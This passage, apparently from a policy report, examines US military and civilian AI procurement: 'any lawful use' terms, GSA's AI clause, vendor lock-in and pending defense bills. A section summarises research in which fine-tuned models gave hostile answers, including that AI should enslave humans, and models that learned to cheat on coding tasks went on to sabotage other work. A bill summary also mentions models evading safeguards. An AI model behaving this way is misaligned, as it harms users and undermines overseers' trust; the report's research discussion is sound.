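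Copying is less reliable when a model reaches the military through an integrator such as Palantir. The AI company's contract with the integrator may then set the limits, and its terms can differ from those in the company's own deal with the Pentagon.

The government came close to copying the rule into civilian contracts. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole federal government, released a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let agencies use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and banned refusals based on a vendor's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required companies to retrain their models.

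GSA backed down after companies objected. Its June draft limited the government's license to the work described in each contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Venable's list of the government's rights under that license no longer includes a ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes the draft as a retreat from the sweeping license proposed in March.

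GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. It took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which makes it agency policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the main changes and does not mention a return to the March license. The final clause requires a vendor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens its model's safeguards. It also allows the government to stop using a model at any time and to test it for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

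The final clause still gives the government some power over vendors' rules. It overrides any company policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The override would have mattered much more under the March license, because any limit on a lawful use would have conflicted with that license. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final version a significant improvement but warns that an official could still use the clause's language on objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor.

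Competition between vendors could spread the military's terms without any written rule. Altman told his staff to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If the Pentagon prefers that offer, other companies have to relax their limits or risk losing the work. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling against Anthropic could make contractors warier of public disputes, so they may relax their limits quietly.

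So far, refusing the Pentagon's terms has not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government. In October, GSA expanded its agreement for civilian agencies to buy Claude, with a 40 percent discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Competition for the public's approval also worked against the Pentagon's pressure. A boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days.

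### Could military training change the public models?

Military preferences could also affect the models the public uses through training. A company might find it cheaper to make one model that rarely refuses requests than to maintain two. Training a model narrowly for military work might also change its behavior in other ways.

The best-known evidence for such side effects is *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

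But the same researchers found that the effect depends on what the training implies. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad change did not appear. They also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests, which is closer to what the Pentagon asked for. These models complied more often but showed much less of the general hostility.

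Anthropic reported a similar pattern in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage other work, but this effect mostly disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Also in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behavior could largely reverse emergent misalignment in a model.

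These results make it unlikely that military training would automatically make a model hostile, because most legitimate military requests come with a context that explains them, as the security class did. But the experiments used small, artificial datasets, and none tested a model trained on real military work. A model that learned to treat every order as lawful might also do so in other tasks.

Even then, the public would be affected only if the company used the same training in its public model, because training a government copy doesn't change the public one. The more immediate risk is to the military, which could end up with a model that behaves differently from the one outside researchers have tested.

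### Should the government or the vendor decide?

The Pentagon argues that elected governments should decide how to use force. Its leaders answer to the president, Congress and the courts, while an AI company's executives answer mainly to its owners. An aircraft maker has no say in which targets its planes bomb. The Pentagon also told OpenAI that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. On this view, a vendor's limit that repeats the law is unnecessary, and one that goes further gives a private company a veto over lawful operations.

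There is also a practical reason, the risk of a refusal in the middle of an operation, which worried both Michael and the appeals court. OpenAI's leadership accepts much of the argument, and Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

This is a good argument against letting companies run military operations, but a weaker one for "any lawful use". A limit that repeats the law can still be useful if it gives someone outside the department a way to notice or prevent a violation. Much surveillance law also predates AI systems that can search millions of records at once, so a use can be lawful just because Congress has never considered it.

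Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts, rather than vendors, should settle questions about surveillance and lethal targeting. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and argues that contracts are a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the public usually can't read it. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote terms on domestic surveillance over a few days, and the public learned of the change from a post on X. The administration is also cutting back the standard federal purchasing rules, which leaves more to each negotiation.

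GSA's clause partly supports her view. The agency published drafts, held a listening session, took two rounds of comments, and dropped the terms vendors objected to most. The final clause also includes a test very similar to one Tillipman had proposed for deciding which information about the government's use of AI should be protected. The Pentagon's agreements had no comparable public process. But GSA heard mostly from companies and specialists, and its clause is still a purchasing rule that it can rewrite without Congress.

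### Would the terms last?

The companies' own policies are a weak barrier because they can change as quickly as contracts. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025. Both companies were already moving toward military work before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" in his memo.

Employees and customers can slow that movement. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter in support of Anthropic's position. Google employees' 2018 protests over Project Maven had more effect, but the company has since returned to defense work. Public pressure seems to work best while a deal is in the news, but most contract changes never get that attention.

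Separate government versions probably do more to keep military terms from applying to everyone else, since OpenAI can give civilian users one set of safeguards and the Pentagon another. But they also make it easier for the military's version to lose its safeguards without anyone else noticing.

European law may reinforce this separation. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it sets no minimum standard for defense contracts. But a company that also sells its model to European civilians still has to meet the Act's requirements for that market, which gives it a reason to keep the civilian safeguards whatever the Pentagon asks for.

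The "any lawful use" rule meets the first condition of the four-part test because contracts with explicit limits were a workable rival. The military used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year. The rule meets the second condition only within defense, where the Pentagon's demand clearly decided the terms. Civilian agencies considered a similar rule and dropped it, and commercial customers still accept vendors' usage policies. It is too early to judge the third condition, because the rule is less than a year old and the Pentagon is still buying.

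The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because contracts are easy to change, which also makes them a poor substitute for law. A new defense secretary could cancel Hegseth's order in a day, and Congress could replace it with a law, as some members have proposed in bills.

The technology built under those contracts could be harder to change. If the Pentagon spends years designing its work around models that rarely refuse, restoring limits would mean retesting systems and retraining staff. Engineers had similar trouble when they tried to make the internet check who was sending data. The vendor of an open-weight model might be unable to restore limits at all, since the government would already have its own copy.

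## Which buying rules keep later choices open?

Switching suppliers costs less when the buyer has planned for it. Before signing a contract, the Pentagon can ask for terms that will make the vendor easier to replace. Afterwards, it has to negotiate with a company that knows how expensive it would be to leave. US defense buyers have six main tools for keeping their choices open:

| Tool | What it makes easier to replace | Main cost |
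|---|---|---|
| Several vendors at once | The model | Testing and approving each model separately |
| Modular open systems | Integration software and the products connected to it | Designing and updating shared interfaces |
| Government rights in data and software | The integrator | Higher prices, or fewer willing sellers |
| Portable prompts, evaluations and tuned models | The model | Staff time, and some repeated work |
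| Short contract terms | Any supplier | Frequent competitions, and less investment by vendors |
| In-house technical staff | The integrator, and advice from vendors | Salaries, and slower work at first |

### How the tools work

Buying from several vendors lets the department switch if one company falls behind or refuses the department's terms. A second source for a chip had to make the same part as the first, but ChatGPT and Gemini can answer the same prompt differently, so the department has to test each model for each job.

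A modular open system has parts that connect through published interfaces, so the buyer can replace one part without rebuilding the others. A law that took effect in 2019 requires major weapons programs to use this approach where practicable, and Hegseth's strategy calls for it in AI. For a language model, the interface might define how a platform sends a document and receives a summary. But a common interface tends to cover only what every product can do. If one company's new model offers something extra, users may have to wait until the standard supports it.

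Rights in data and software determine whether the government can change a product or give it to another contractor. Under the usual defense rules, these rights depend mainly on who paid for development. The government gets unlimited rights in technical work it fully funded. If the government and the contractor shared the cost, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which let it share the work with other contractors for government projects but not for commercial ones. Commercial software normally comes with the vendor's standard license, which allows much less.

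Stronger rights would help most with integration. If the department had government purpose rights in a platform's data definitions, it could give those definitions to a rival integrator. The same rights would help little with a model that runs in its vendor's cloud, because the vendor never hands over the weights. Owning the physical equipment may not be enough either. The government owned the rubber plants, but the operators' patents helped keep outsiders from bidding for them.

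Portability is how easily the work users do around one model carries over to another. Prompts are easy to copy because they are text, but a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another. Evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with known good answers, carry over better because they are based on the job instead of a particular model. A buyer with its own good evaluations can check a replacement without relying on the seller's claims.

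Tuned models are the hardest to move. Tuning changes a model's weights, which the maker of a proprietary model usually keeps. The buyer can save the training examples and repeat the tuning on another model, but must pay for the work again. With an open-weight model, the buyer can keep the tuned copy.

Short contracts let the department reconsider its choice often, but they work badly when security approval is slow. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was for two years, and approval can take 18 months, so a newcomer on the same terms could spend three-quarters of its contract waiting. Faster approval would therefore do more for competition than shorter contracts.

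The department needs in-house staff to use the other tools, because someone has to write the evaluations, maintain the interfaces and notice when a vendor's advice is self-serving. But it has to compete with AI companies for these people.

### Rules already in force

The most direct federal rule against lock-in is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to seek contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and transparent pricing. It also bars vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. The rules apply to purchases put out for bids from about the start of October 2025.

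But the memorandum, which contains the clearest federal rules on portability, does not cover AI that an agency buys as part of a national security system. That category includes classified networks, where replacing a supplier is hardest. The Pentagon may follow the same practices there, but the memorandum does not require it to.

The defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 partly fills this gap. According to Legis1, it set up a team from across the Pentagon to assess AI models and a task force to create "sandboxes" where staff can safely experiment with AI. For intelligence agencies, the law requires model contract terms that address data rights and reduce dependence on proprietary information, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. These terms only help if officials insist on them when a vendor objects.

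Madeline Field writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not taken advantage of the flexible buying authorities of recent years.

Rules written for other purposes can also remove choices. When the General Services Administration revised its AI clause for civilian agencies in the summer of 2026, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Excluding it would have denied agencies the one kind of model a buyer can keep after a contract ends.

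### What Congress might add

The fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would go further, but its passage has been unusually difficult. The House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran, and the House tied it to a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A vote to take up the Senate's version failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against, but POGO (2026), a watchdog group, noted that negotiators could still work from the committee's text.

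Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026) reports that in early November a representative of government contractors expected work on the bill to resume "almost immediately". The House committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only the House's own documents, with no compromise text. The AI provisions are therefore best read as proposals that could still change or be dropped.

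The provision most likely to help new vendors would create a standard process for approving AI models. The draft provision in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets a goal of putting models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Officials could reuse security paperwork and count protections a platform already has, instead of starting again for each product. They would also have to measure how long approval takes and report to Congress every year from fiscal 2027 to 2030. According to MeriTalk, the full committee kept this framework in the bill it approved.

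The House draft defines a shared platform as one that serves several parts of the department, not a single program or mission. GenAI.mil fits that definition, but it is less clear that Maven does.

Another section of the draft would let the department use any of its main budget accounts at any stage of a software product's life. This could make switching easier, because officials could use the same kind of money to replace a product as to maintain it.

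The House and Senate also want to make government purpose rights the default. Their proposals accompany measures to let the armed forces repair their own equipment, so lawmakers may have had aircraft parts in mind more than AI. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the default would cover everything a contractor delivers. A company wanting stronger control would have to prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence". The Chamber says the department can already negotiate and pay for extra rights, and it prefers a House proposal for a mediation body and an intellectual property ombudsman.

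The Chamber speaks for the companies that would lose control, but its concern about investment is reasonable. An AI company that earns most of its money from civilians could decline to sell. But a buyer that waits until it needs the rights will pay more, because by then it cannot switch vendors. A sensible compromise would be for the department to buy rights to data definitions and connections at the start, while vendors are still competing, but not to the model's weights.

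It is uncertain how much a new default would affect frontier AI. Under other transaction agreements, the two sides negotiate these rights themselves. Madeline Field points out that the Senate version also does not address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. This omission matters for frontier AI because model makers often supply the military through an integrator.

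The Senate bill would also require contractors that use AI to submit a list of the AI's components before they win a contract and to update it within 48 hours of a change, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. These lists could show the Pentagon when products from different companies depend on the same model. From January 2028, the Pentagon would send Congress annual reports on market power in AI.

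A separate bill, S. 1775, proposes a similar report and much stronger buying rules. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*, it would cover companies with at least $50 million in defense contracts for cloud, data or AI models in any of the previous five years. The department would have to award those contracts competitively, keep exclusive rights to its data, and prioritize modular systems. It would also have to favor using several clouds unless that was infeasible or a security risk. Of all the bills, S. 1775 comes closest to covering every layer of dependence.

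The bipartisan bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026 is mainly about security. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, and disclose past security incidents and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would also have 72 hours to report serious incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report major vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by a model.

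This bill, which has not become law, would give the department earlier warning that it might need to switch suppliers, but it would not make any supplier easier to replace. The warning is useful only if another model is ready. The reports would cost money to prepare, but the $100 million threshold should exempt most startups.

### Does having several vendors prevent lock-in?

The Pentagon says its multi-vendor approach prevents "AI vendor lock". For models, the move away from Claude mostly supports this.

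The claim is much weaker for integration, because Maven's users reach every model through Palantir's software. If Palantir raised its prices or fell behind, having a choice of models would not help.

The department can choose among cloud providers when it starts a project, but it may not be able to switch later. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all signed agreements for the classified networks in May 2026. Toh and Mullins cite a report about a custom-built cloud that the Navy could not move off Microsoft's Azure service without rebuilding it. Also, if two AI models run on the same cloud, a failure there would stop both.

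The vendors also share contract terms. Vincent reports that all eight companies in the May agreements committed to providing AI "for lawful operational use". A future defense secretary who wanted stricter limits could not get them just by moving work among these companies, although changing a contract is much easier than replacing a platform.

### The case for commitment

Keeping options open is a form of insurance that can cost more than it is worth. Suppose that keeping a second product tested and ready costs $10 million a year and cuts the cost of a sudden switch from $100 million to $40 million. The backup saves money on average only if the chance of needing to switch in a given year is more than one in six. A chance that high seems plausible for AI models, which overtake each other every few months. The Pentagon is less likely to need to replace Maven in a given year, but an unprepared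 switch would probably cost far more.

Dividing orders can also slow learning. If two suppliers each get half the orders and learn nothing from each other, each is one doubling of output behind where a single supplier would be. The price of early integrated circuits fell by about 23 percent per doubling, so splitting production this way would have raised the cost of each chip by about 30 percent. For jet engines, RAND found a saving of about 3 percent per doubling, so splitting production would raise the cost of each engine by only about 3 percent.

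Dividing the Pentagon's work among three model makers probably wouldn't make any of their models much worse. A company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, and its engineers learn mostly from civilian use and their own research. But the Pentagon would have to test each model separately, and its staff would have to learn how each one behaves.

Long-term commitment makes more sense for products with few civilian buyers and expensive factories. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants to spend $40.6 billion on new multiyear contracts for nine types of missile and interceptor, because the military needs far more of them. A manufacturer has little reason to build a production line for Patriot interceptors for a one-year order. The argument for commitment is less clear for the Pentagon's proposed AI data centers. A long contract could help finance buildings and power supplies, but committing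 to particular chips for as long would leave the department with old ones.

A company new to defense work may need a first contract more than a long one. The Air Force's open research competitions awarded contracts that lasted only three months, and these helped small companies win further military work.

The department can also commit to a standard without committing to a supplier. Its 1983 order to adopt TCP/IP limited the ARPANET's users to one protocol, but any manufacturer could build equipment for it. A common interface for AI models could work the same way, and would give companies a reason to invest in products that fit it.

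Officials could fix the wrong details too early, as the internet's designers did with the 32-bit address. An interface designed for chatbots that answer one question at a time could suit agents badly, since agents may work for hours, use other software and pass tasks to each other. The department could reduce this risk by standardizing only the connections that several vendors already use and setting a date to review those standards.
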